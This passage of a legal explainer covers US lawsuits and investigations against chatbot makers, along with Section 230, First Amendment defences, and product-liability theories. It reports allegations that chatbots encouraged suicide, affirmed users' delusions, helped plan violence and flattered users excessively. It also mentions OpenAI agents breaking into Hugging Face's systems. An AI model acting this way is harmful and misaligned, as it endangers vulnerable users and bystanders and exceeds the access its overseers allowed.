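# Legal liability and regulation for chatbots that encourage illegal or harmful conduct

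## What are chatbot makers accused of, and what must a court find to hold them liable?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are general-purpose chatbots used for work, study and advice. Companion chatbots, such as those on the Character.AI app, give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Since 2024, bereaved families, victims of violence and several US state attorneys general have sued the companies behind these products, alleging among other things that the chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves, attack other people or break the law. The usual defendant is the developer, the company that builds the model or the chatbot. Most of the cases are American, and most of the claims fall under state law, much of which long predates chatbots.

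### The conduct alleged

Many of the suits concern suicide. One mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In a suit against Google, a North Carolina couple allege that Gemini, running on school-issued laptops, drew their 13-year-old daughter into an obsession and coached her towards suicide (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

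In other cases, a chatbot allegedly fed a user's delusion before the user harmed someone else. The heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman are suing OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoia before he killed her and then himself (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*, 2025). A victim in such a case may never have used the chatbot, which makes it harder to show that the developer owed that person a legal duty.

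Some plaintiffs complain of bad advice rather than violence. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the insurer's version. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. When she asked about reopening it a year later, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed ruled that out. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it said yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The insurer says she went on to file 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and then brought a new lawsuit (ABA Journal, *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*). The insurer also says that her filings included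 a fabricated citation.

Chatbot makers are also accused of causing death through bad advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine when it drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

### Why encouragement by a machine is a hard case

A person can commit a crime by encouragement alone. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld the conviction of Michelle Carter, who as a teenager had urged her boyfriend by text and phone to end his life. Massachusetts had no statute against assisting suicide, so prosecutors charged involuntary manslaughter and had to prove that wanton or reckless conduct caused the death. The trial judge concluded that Carter's encouragement, together with her failure to act,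 had overpowered her boyfriend's will to live, according to Justia's summary, *Commonwealth v. Carter*. Carter also argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected her words, but the Supreme Judicial Court disagreed. It described the crime as "the wanton or reckless pressuring of a vulnerable person to commit suicide", in a passage quoted in Lexipol's *Commonwealth v. Carter, 115 N.E.3d 559 (Mass. 2019)*.

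A chatbot does not fit easily in Carter's place. Recklessness requires someone who recognizes a grave risk, or should, and goes ahead anyway. Offences such as soliciting or aiding a crime usually require more than recklessness, because the accused must have wanted the crime to happen or at least known about it. No court has treated what happens inside a language model as a guilty mind, and a chatbot is not a legal person whom a prosecutor could charge. A company is a legal person, so the question is what the company did and what the people who run it knew.

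Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is investigating whether OpenAI is criminally liable for the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died. Under the legal theory in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that another person commits or attempts may be as guilty as the perpetrator. Uthmeier added that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". The difficulty is that ChatGPT is not a person. Uthmeier has acknowledged this but insists that there is "nothing new" about holding corporations liable for crimes, as FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* reports.

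His subpoenas fit that approach. They demand OpenAI's policies and training materials on user threats from March 2024 onwards, and lists of its executives and managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. These documents could show who at the company knew of the danger and what they decided to do about it. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged illegal or harmful activity (Fortune, 2026).

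By 29 September 2026, when Rohrer wrote *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026), the investigation extended to possible criminal charges, but no charge against the company was publicly known. Earlier that month, Uthmeier had called for a new law. He conceded that "you can't lock up a company" and said his office was still examining how much executives knew and intended, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* describes his proposal, under which a company whose product aided or abetted a crime could face fines, restitution to victims, court-ordered oversight and suspension of its business in Florida. Lawmakers would take it up in the session that begins in March. His call for a new law suggests some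 doubt, even in his own office, about how far existing law reaches.

The same problem can arise in a civil suit if the plaintiff chooses a claim that depends on intent. Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of tortious interference with a contract (deliberately inducing someone to break an agreement) and of aiding Dela Torre's abuse of the courts. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT generates text by predicting words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that these claims require. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and allegedly knew of the conversations because it monitors chats. The insurer also cites legal scholars who find that AI agents show some outward signs that courts associate with intent, such as persistence and changes of strategy. OpenAI argues that persistence is not enough and that the test is whether the system desired the outcome.

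Kalish thinks OpenAI is being inconsistent, because the company also praises ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice. That criticism seems hasty, since a tool can be useful without having intentions, as a legal handbook is. Nippon Life has better support in OpenAI's own report on an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI called the agents "hyperfocused" and described what they knew. Even so, an engineer's shorthand for a program's behaviour is weak evidence that OpenAI meant to disrupt an insurance settlement in Illinois.

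### The routes to liability

Most plaintiffs rely mainly on claims for which they need not prove that anyone intended harm.

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care where the law requires it. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, that the defendant breached that duty by acting less carefully than a reasonable company would have, that the breach caused the harm, and that the plaintiff suffered damage of a kind the law compensates.

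Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must show that the product was defective but need not prove that the maker was careless. The plaintiff may allege a manufacturing defect, where one copy departs from its intended design; a design defect, where the design itself makes the product unreasonably dangerous; or a failure to warn of dangers that the maker knew or should have known about. Lawyers at the firm Epstein Becker Green note that strict liability and negligence overlap, since design and warning claims can also require a court to consider whether the maker behaved reasonably. They expect courts to treat AI as a product in some respects and a service in others. Courts judge service providers by their conduct, often against professional standards, and the lawyers consider that framework more favorable to defendants.

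A wrongful death claim lets relatives, or the estate on their behalf, recover damages for a death. They generally have to prove an underlying wrong, such as negligence or a defective product.

Consumer-protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company can be accused over what it told its customers. For example, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, Florida claims in a civil suit that OpenAI and Altman, its chief executive, marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, and failed to warn of its dangers.

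Finally, a plaintiff may allege breach of a specific statute. An injured person can sue under a statute only if it gives private parties the right to sue, known as a private right of action, or if a court finds that one is implied. The choice of statute also matters. Illinois has a 1917 act that bars corporations from providing legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit for OpenAI. Nippon Life instead relied on an older act aimed at unlicensed individuals, so it has to argue that the act also covers a company and its software.

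### What happens in a civil case

A plaintiff starts a civil case by filing a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss (called a demurrer in California state courts), a request to end the case early because the claims would fail even if the alleged facts were true. The judge hears no witnesses at this point and assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

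If the case is not dismissed, the parties enter discovery, in which they exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. The plaintiff in a chatbot case can then obtain complete conversation logs, safety tests and internal messages. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants if the evidence leaves no real factual dispute to try. At trial the jury, or a judge sitting alone, decides what happened. The plaintiff normally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required to convict Carter. The loser can appeal. The parties can settle at any stage, and a settlement is not a finding of fault.

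When a judge refuses to dismiss a case, the judge has decided only that the allegations would support a legal claim if they were proved. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over the death of her 14-year-old son, had reached only that stage in May 2025. For a case that reached a verdict, one has to look to social media. In *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a young woman alleged that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had caused her addiction and depression. According to Epstein Becker Green, the California judge rejected Meta's free-speech argument as a ground for dismissal. That ruling allowed the case to go to trial, where a jury heard the evidence and found for the plaintiff in March 2026.

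### An invented case: the neighbour

Suppose a man tells a general-purpose chatbot that he means to hurt his neighbour, whom he names. Over several days, the chatbot's replies endorse his reasons and help him plan. He then attacks the neighbour, who survives with serious injuries and sues the developer for negligence. This case is hypothetical, but Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a similar suit, whose plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then produced a "personalized plan" for killing him.

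The developer would first argue that it owed the neighbour no duty, because the neighbour was not a customer and American courts are generally reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime. OpenAI takes this position in a suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The neighbour has an unusually strong reply, because the man told the chatbot his purpose and named his target. The developer would say that none of its staff saw the messages, and the neighbour would answer that a company that scans conversations automatically cannot disclaim knowledge of what its own system could detect. The neighbour would add that the complaint is mainly about the help the chatbot gave, and only secondarily about the failure to warn.

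A prior report from the victim would strengthen the claim, but the invented neighbour made none. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a California case in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him produce false clinical-style reports about her. She says she reported him to OpenAI in November, and that the company called the report serious and then went silent. According to The Decoder, police arrested him in January on charges that included four counts of making bomb threats.

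The argument over breach is about what a careful developer would have built. The neighbour would say that the chatbot should have refused to help, ended the conversation or passed it to a human reviewer. PBS reports that in a suit over the Florida shooting, a victim's widow argues that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate. The developer would point to its existing safeguards and to the risk of false alarms, since people vent, joke and write fiction. OpenAI's public answer in the Florida case, that its chatbot supplied facts anyone could look up, would help much less here because this chatbot spent several days agreeing with a man's reasons for hurting someone.

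Causation may be the neighbour's weakest point. The man already intended violence when he came to the chatbot, and the developer would argue that he would have attacked anyway. It would also call the attack a superseding cause, meaning a later act by a third person that breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The neighbour would need evidence, probably from the logs, that the man was wavering until the replies strengthened his resolve, or that the attack depended on the planning help. Many courts accept proof that a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, a phrase the Florida widow's lawyers use in the complaint quoted by CyberScoop. On superseding cause, the neighbour's best answer is that the chatbot's help was careless precisely because this man might turn violent. *Carter* offers some support for the idea that words can cause another person's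 act. But the victim there was vulnerable, and the trial judge found that Carter's pressure overcame his will, whereas the man in this case may have needed no persuading.

Nobody would seriously dispute that the neighbour suffered damage. The parties would argue over the amount, and over how much of it the developer should pay when the attacker is plainly at fault.

### Whether any court has held a chatbot maker liable

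According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of federal dockets and attorneys general's websites, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. *Garcia* (No. 6:24-cv-01903, Middle District of Florida) settled before any jury heard the evidence, and the plaintiffs permanently dismissed the case on 15 October 2026.

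## Does Section 230 or the First Amendment protect what a chatbot says?

Two federal protections can defeat a state-law claim over a chatbot's words, even if those words caused harm and the developer was careless. Section 230, a 1996 statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech. It also applies to private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages for speech is using the government's power against that speech. A developer that wins a motion to dismiss on either ground avoids discovery as well as liability.

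### How Section 230 works

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress responded by passing Section 230 so that services could remove some posts without becoming liable for the rest.

The Section 230 defence has three requirements. The defendant must provide an "interactive computer service", a broad term that covers most websites and apps. The plaintiff's claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information. And that information must come from "another information content provider".

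An online chatbot is very probably an interactive computer service. A claim that its words drove someone to suicide treats the developer as a publisher or speaker, though a claim about missing age checks might not. Most of the argument is therefore about who provided the information. Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. If the developer is partly responsible for a reply, it counts as a provider even if the user is partly responsible too.

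Read literally, the words "in part" could strip protection from a website that corrects a user's spelling. Courts avoid that result with the "material contribution" test, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Under this test, a service loses protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The court gave the example of a website that deletes the word "not" from a user's statement that someone did not steal a painting. Roommates.com required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, then filtered housing listings by their answers. The court held that the company had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content because it demanded those answers, but that it remained immune for whatever users chose to write in an open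 comments box.

### Three kinds of output

If a user asks a chatbot what a web page says about a local doctor, and the chatbot quotes the page word for word, including a false accusation, the developer has a strong claim to immunity because the accusation came from the page's author. The developer would have no claim to immunity if the model had invented the quotation.

A summary of several pages is a harder case. If one page contains the accusation and the summary repeats it, the page's author is still the source of the unlawful content. But if the chatbot confuses two doctors with the same surname, the accusation against the innocent one is new. Glyn Moody describes a similar German case in a July 2026 post on Techdirt's *liability* page. Google's AI-written search summaries had associated two Munich publishers with scams by mixing in information about other companies, and none of the linked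 sources made that connection. A Munich court treated the summaries as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction. German courts do not apply Section 230, but an American court using the *Roommates.com* test could reach the same result on those facts.

If a user says he is thinking of ending his life and the chatbot writes a message urging him to do it, the encouragement that makes the message harmful comes from the chatbot alone. It is hard to think of a more material contribution. The developer would be in a stronger position only if the user had dictated the message and asked the chatbot to repeat it.

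### The argument over immunity

Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230 as members of the House of Representatives, said in 2023 that it does not cover what generative AI produces. Courts give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote, but the statute's text supports Cox and Wyden's reading, since it defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. Bills in Congress would expressly exclude AI from the statute.

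Jess Miers, a lawyer who specialises in Section 230, made the best-known case for immunity in 2023. She compared ChatGPT to a search engine or an autocomplete tool because it produces nothing until a user prompts it and builds its answers from patterns in text that other people wrote. The statute offers some support for her argument because it expressly covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) also offers some support. In that case, a Google search result ran together text from two neighbouring court cases and seemed to link a man to child indecency. A federal appeals court held Google immune because it had only shortened and displayed text from elsewhere.

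These arguments work well for quotations and faithful summaries but are much weaker for the message urging self-harm. Digesting content still requires content from someone else. The people whose writing a model learned from did not write its sentences, just as the novelists a writer has read did not write her book. Section 230 also leaves the original author open to suit, but if neither the user nor anyone on the web wrote the harmful sentence, immunity for the developer would leave the victim with nobody to sue for it.

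### *Bouck v. Meta* and other rulings

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* under Section 230. The investors who sued alleged that scammers had used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to lure them into buying Chinese penny stocks, and that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which turns an advertiser's message into new text and images, had generated some of the false statements. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' inspiration, but wrote, "that language is still the creation of Meta" (quoted in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Eric Goldman's blog).

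On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, a companion case about similar frauds. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and Seeborg held that Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers alone had written the falsehoods. Goldman, a law professor, suggests *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 may cover a model that reproduces existing material verbatim but not one that produces something new. If that is right, a developer gains little by pointing to the user's prompt, because the scammers in *Bouck* supplied both a prompt and a dishonest purpose, and Meta still lost the argument.

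*Bouck* is only one trial judge's decision on unproven allegations. On 11 June 2026 Seeborg dismissed the case on a different ground, because a 1998 federal statute bars many state-law suits over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The investors had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta itself helped to make the false statements, and that same argument brought their suit under the 1998 statute. That statute would not bar a family's suit over a suicide.

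Seeborg's March ruling also concerns what a company knows. Meta responded to a claim of aiding fraud by saying that software, not people, had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg called this response "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software. That supports the invented neighbour's argument about automatic scanning. Goldman finds the reasoning superficial. Software now screens enormous amounts of material without human involvement, and Seeborg did not examine when what it detects should count as something the company knows.

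In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let a defamation suit over chatbot output continue on 24 July 2026, without ruling on Section 230. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots invented accusations against him, including sexual assault and a criminal record. Google did not invoke Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, and it assumed for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory. It challenged Starbuck's allegations about damages, about whether anyone else had received the statements, and about Google's state of mind.

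In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection (Cope 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). Mike Masnick, on Techdirt's *section 230* page, objects that the statute's main value was to end weak cases early, and that the court has reduced it to a defence against liability. Trial judges can still dismiss such cases at the start. But a developer in the western states that loses its motion, even one with a good Section 230 argument, will usually have to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before it can appeal the Section 230 ruling.

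### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A developer's First Amendment defense can conflict with its Section 230 defense. Claiming a chatbot's words as the company's own expression helps under the First Amendment, but Section 230 favors a developer that can attribute the words to someone else. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court denied TikTok Section 230 protection for its video recommendations because it treated them as the company's own speech.

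When Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, the company relied on the First Amendment and did not seek dismissal under Section 230. Section 230 would have been hard to apply because Garcia alleged that even user-created characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data.

This account follows Garcia's allegations, as Judge Anne Conway set them out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company after Google declined to release a chatbot they had built there. Sewell began using the app in April 2023, at 14. He talked mostly with characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*, and some conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he was addicted.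 He withdrew from his family and left his school's junior basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app and blamed social media.

His parents took his phone away on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and wrote to a character called Daenerys that he would come home to her. The character asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked what would happen if he came home right away, it replied, "please do my sweet king". Moments later he fatally injured himself, and he died an hour afterwards. That exchange does not mention suicide. Garcia's case depended on the preceding months of conversation, in which she said characters had talked about suicide, and on her claim that the app led a child to believe the characters were real.

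All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, as Conway noted, so Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive its output. Parties cannot normally assert other people's rights, but Conway let the company do so. She compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a drinking-age law on behalf of young male customers.

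The company still had to show that the output was speech, and it did not persuade Conway. It had compared its characters to figures in video games and people on social media, two media that the First Amendment protects. Conway answered that protection depends on how a new medium resembles a protected one, not merely on whether it does, and courts protect video games because they communicate ideas. A large language model (LLM) generates a chatbot's replies, and in her view the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

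Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett had asked whether any human makes a choice about expression when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that kind of automated decision, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage". This was narrower than a ruling that chatbot output is not speech, and the company could raise the argument again once there was evidence.

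Conway allowed nearly all the other claims to continue. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. She found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, a failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. The claims against Google also survived. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app, supplied its computing infrastructure and known of the dangers from its own research. If true, this could make Google liable both as a component maker and for aiding the wrongdoing. Conway permanently dismissed one claim, Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She held that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and that, in any case, it was directed at Sewell when Garcia, his mother, was not present.

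### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Garcia's lawyers argued that the First Amendment does not protect a chatbot's predictive text, and that even if it did, it would not protect the kind of output that led to Sewell's death, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief on the same side, arguing that a model generates text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. After the ruling, the Tech Justice Law Project praised Conway in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) for reaching what it called the core issue, whether the model was a defective product.

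Free-speech advocates were dismayed by Conway's ruling. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a group that litigates for free expression, supports an immediate appeal and calls Conway's analysis "cursory". It warns that early decisions about a new medium can become defaults for decades. It also says that Conway presumed the output was not expressive and overlooked some of the people whose rights were at stake. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, likewise says that "no" would be an unfortunate answer. Eric Goldman, in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, was baffled that anyone needed to explain why words are speech. He imagined that defence lawyers would take "at this stage" as an invitation to change Conway's mind at summary judgment. But he also saw a gap in the company's position,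 since it was unclear what First Amendment role the company had if it did not claim to be the publisher.

The law professors Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in a 2023 article that the First Amendment should generally protect AI output because people have a right to receive information and to use AI to create their own speech, and because the companies that build the models make expressive choices. The right to receive information has a solid precedent in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), where the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political propaganda from abroad without asking whether its foreign authors had First Amendment rights.

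The critics seem right that the lack of a human author is not enough to deny chatbot output First Amendment protection. If it were, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor, and people who wanted to read that criticism would have no constitutional objection. Conway's doubts are more convincing as a criticism of how the defendants argued their motion than as a reason to deny chatbot output any protection.

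### When speech can still lead to liability

Even if a court decides that a chatbot's output is speech, the plaintiff may still win. The First Amendment requires a public figure suing for defamation to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Starbuck*, Adams applied that rule to Google without having to decide whether its chatbot was speaking. Starbuck must ultimately show that the people at Google responsible for the output had that state of mind, so his alleged warnings to its legal department matter.

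Different rules apply to speech that encourages violence or suicide. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish incitement only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the words are likely to produce it. This test fits most chatbot cases poorly because a developer rarely intends any particular crime, the harm may come weeks after the conversation, and suicide is generally not a crime. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's music had incited a 19-year-old to kill himself.

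Courts also deny protection to speech that is integral to a crime, such as an agreement to commit robbery. The Massachusetts court used this principle to uphold Michelle Carter's conviction. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), however, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a state ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. A publisher's intent can also matter. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed after the publisher conceded, for purposes of its motion, that it had intended to help criminals.

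A chatbot developer is unlikely to make that concession. The lack of human intent helps plaintiffs argue that the output is not speech, but if they lose that argument, it also makes incitement or aiding a crime harder to prove. Their best reply is that a chatbot, unlike a song or a book, answers one person who has just described his own state of mind, which makes its messages more like Carter's than Osbourne's. That still does not prove intent, which helps explain why plaintiffs put so much effort into claims about design and warnings.

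### How *Garcia* ended

Conway never had to return to the speech question. In January 2026 the parties told her they had agreed in principle to settle, and the case was permanently dismissed on 15 October.

Three days before that dismissal, Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. It faced several suits from families who said their children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In its filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It is seeking a buyer under court supervision and will close the platform if no suitable bid arrives, according to its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). A bankruptcy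 filing normally halts other lawsuits against the company, so families with unresolved claims may have to compete with its other creditors for the proceeds of any sale. Such a filing does not normally protect co-defendants such as Google.

In a suit against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, a victim's widow has told a federal court that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

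## Is a chatbot a defective product, and what care does its developer owe?

A developer that cannot rely on Section 230 or the First Amendment still has defenses under ordinary state law. It can argue that a chatbot is not a product, so strict liability does not apply, and that the developer owed the injured person no duty of care, so a negligence claim fails. The product question is now before Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court, who is overseeing 33 suits against OpenAI.

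### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, coordinated twelve suits from four California counties as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). One judge manages them all, but each plaintiff still has to prove a particular injury. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, who started using ChatGPT as a study aid and died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. The Raines opposed the coordination, which OpenAI supported.

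At a July hearing, plaintiffs' lawyers predicted that there would soon be 50 or more suits, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). There were 33 on 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Schulman appears not to have ruled on a demurrer or set a trial date.

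The lawyers who asked for coordination blame a combination of features: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms that suggest empathy, a habit of affirming whatever the user feels, pressure to keep the conversation going, and round-the-clock availability. Matthew Bergman, one of those lawyers, told reporters that companies had deliberately chosen "to prioritize emotional intimacy over safety". OpenAI says in its court filings that ChatGPT is a service.

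### Product or service

American law traditionally defines a product as a tangible thing sold for use, and extends the category to other things distributed and used similarly. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says that courts have typically viewed software as a service, and that it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. OpenAI can point out that users don't receive a copy of ChatGPT. It runs on the company's computers, changes often and writes a different answer for each user, much as an accountant does different work for each client.

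The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI built the model before any of them used it and released it to hundreds of millions of people, none of whom could inspect it or negotiate over its design. The California Supreme Court adopted strict liability in 1963, in a case about a power tool, so that manufacturers would bear the cost of injuries that buyers were powerless to prevent. That reasoning applies about as well to a mass-market chatbot.

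California trial judges have disagreed about whether product liability claims against apps can proceed, and their rulings don't bind Schulman. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a San Diego judge tentatively let a strict liability claim continue because the plaintiffs had alleged that the Uber app was a product, which she said they could prove later. That approach would get the ChatGPT plaintiffs past a demurrer. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court rejected the product liability claims but allowed negligence claims about the same designs.

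Kuhl's decision limits how much the ChatGPT plaintiffs can rely on the March 2026 verdict in *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a case tried in her courtroom. The jury found negligence but did not decide that Instagram was a product. The verdict does show that jurors will blame software design for psychological harm, and plaintiffs who lose the product argument can make the same complaints about design in a negligence claim.

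Plaintiffs who could sue only for negligence would lose two advantages that strict liability offers in California. First, strict liability lets bystanders as well as users recover, so a victim who never used the chatbot would not have to establish a duty of care. Second, California law bars plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove negligence, but the state's supreme court held in 1974 that this bar does not apply to strict liability. The difference could matter to the Raines, because OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents of teenagers in distress after they sued, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

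### When is a design defective?

California has two tests for a design defect, both from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The Raines rely on this test, which suits them because jurors need no expert testimony to conclude that parents do not expect a homework aid to coach a child towards suicide. But the California Supreme Court has reserved the test for products whose everyday use gives people a fair idea of how safe they should be. OpenAI could argue that ordinary users do not know how safe a language model should be after months of conversation.

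Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its advantages. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to justify the design. The jury weighs how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost with it. Many other states instead require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

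ChatGPT allegedly tends to agree with users' delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT told him that he was not crazy, that someone had implanted computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

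The potential harm is extremely serious. It is unlikely for any one user, but OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The estimate does not measure how many of them ChatGPT made worse.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used, in April 2025 because it was too flattering, so the company could evidently detect and reduce excessive agreement. Its better argument against a safer design is that the change could hurt some users. Some people who say that someone is spying on them are right, and a chatbot that dismissed all such claims would fail real victims of stalking. But the plaintiffs can propose a narrower change, in which the chatbot refuses to confirm that a named relative is plotting against the user and suggests talking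 to a doctor. Users would lose little of value. The plaintiffs would still need experts to show that this design would have kept working over hundreds of hours, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

A product with a defensible design may still need a warning. Under strict liability, California requires warnings about risks that the maker knew of or could have discovered from the science of the time. A negligence claim requires showing that a reasonable company would have given a warning. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, says his son "wouldn't have touched it" had he known of a risk. A warning might well have reached the parents of a healthy teenager. It seems less likely that one would have stopped Soelberg,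 who by his estate's account already trusted the chatbot over his family.

### Defects and ideas

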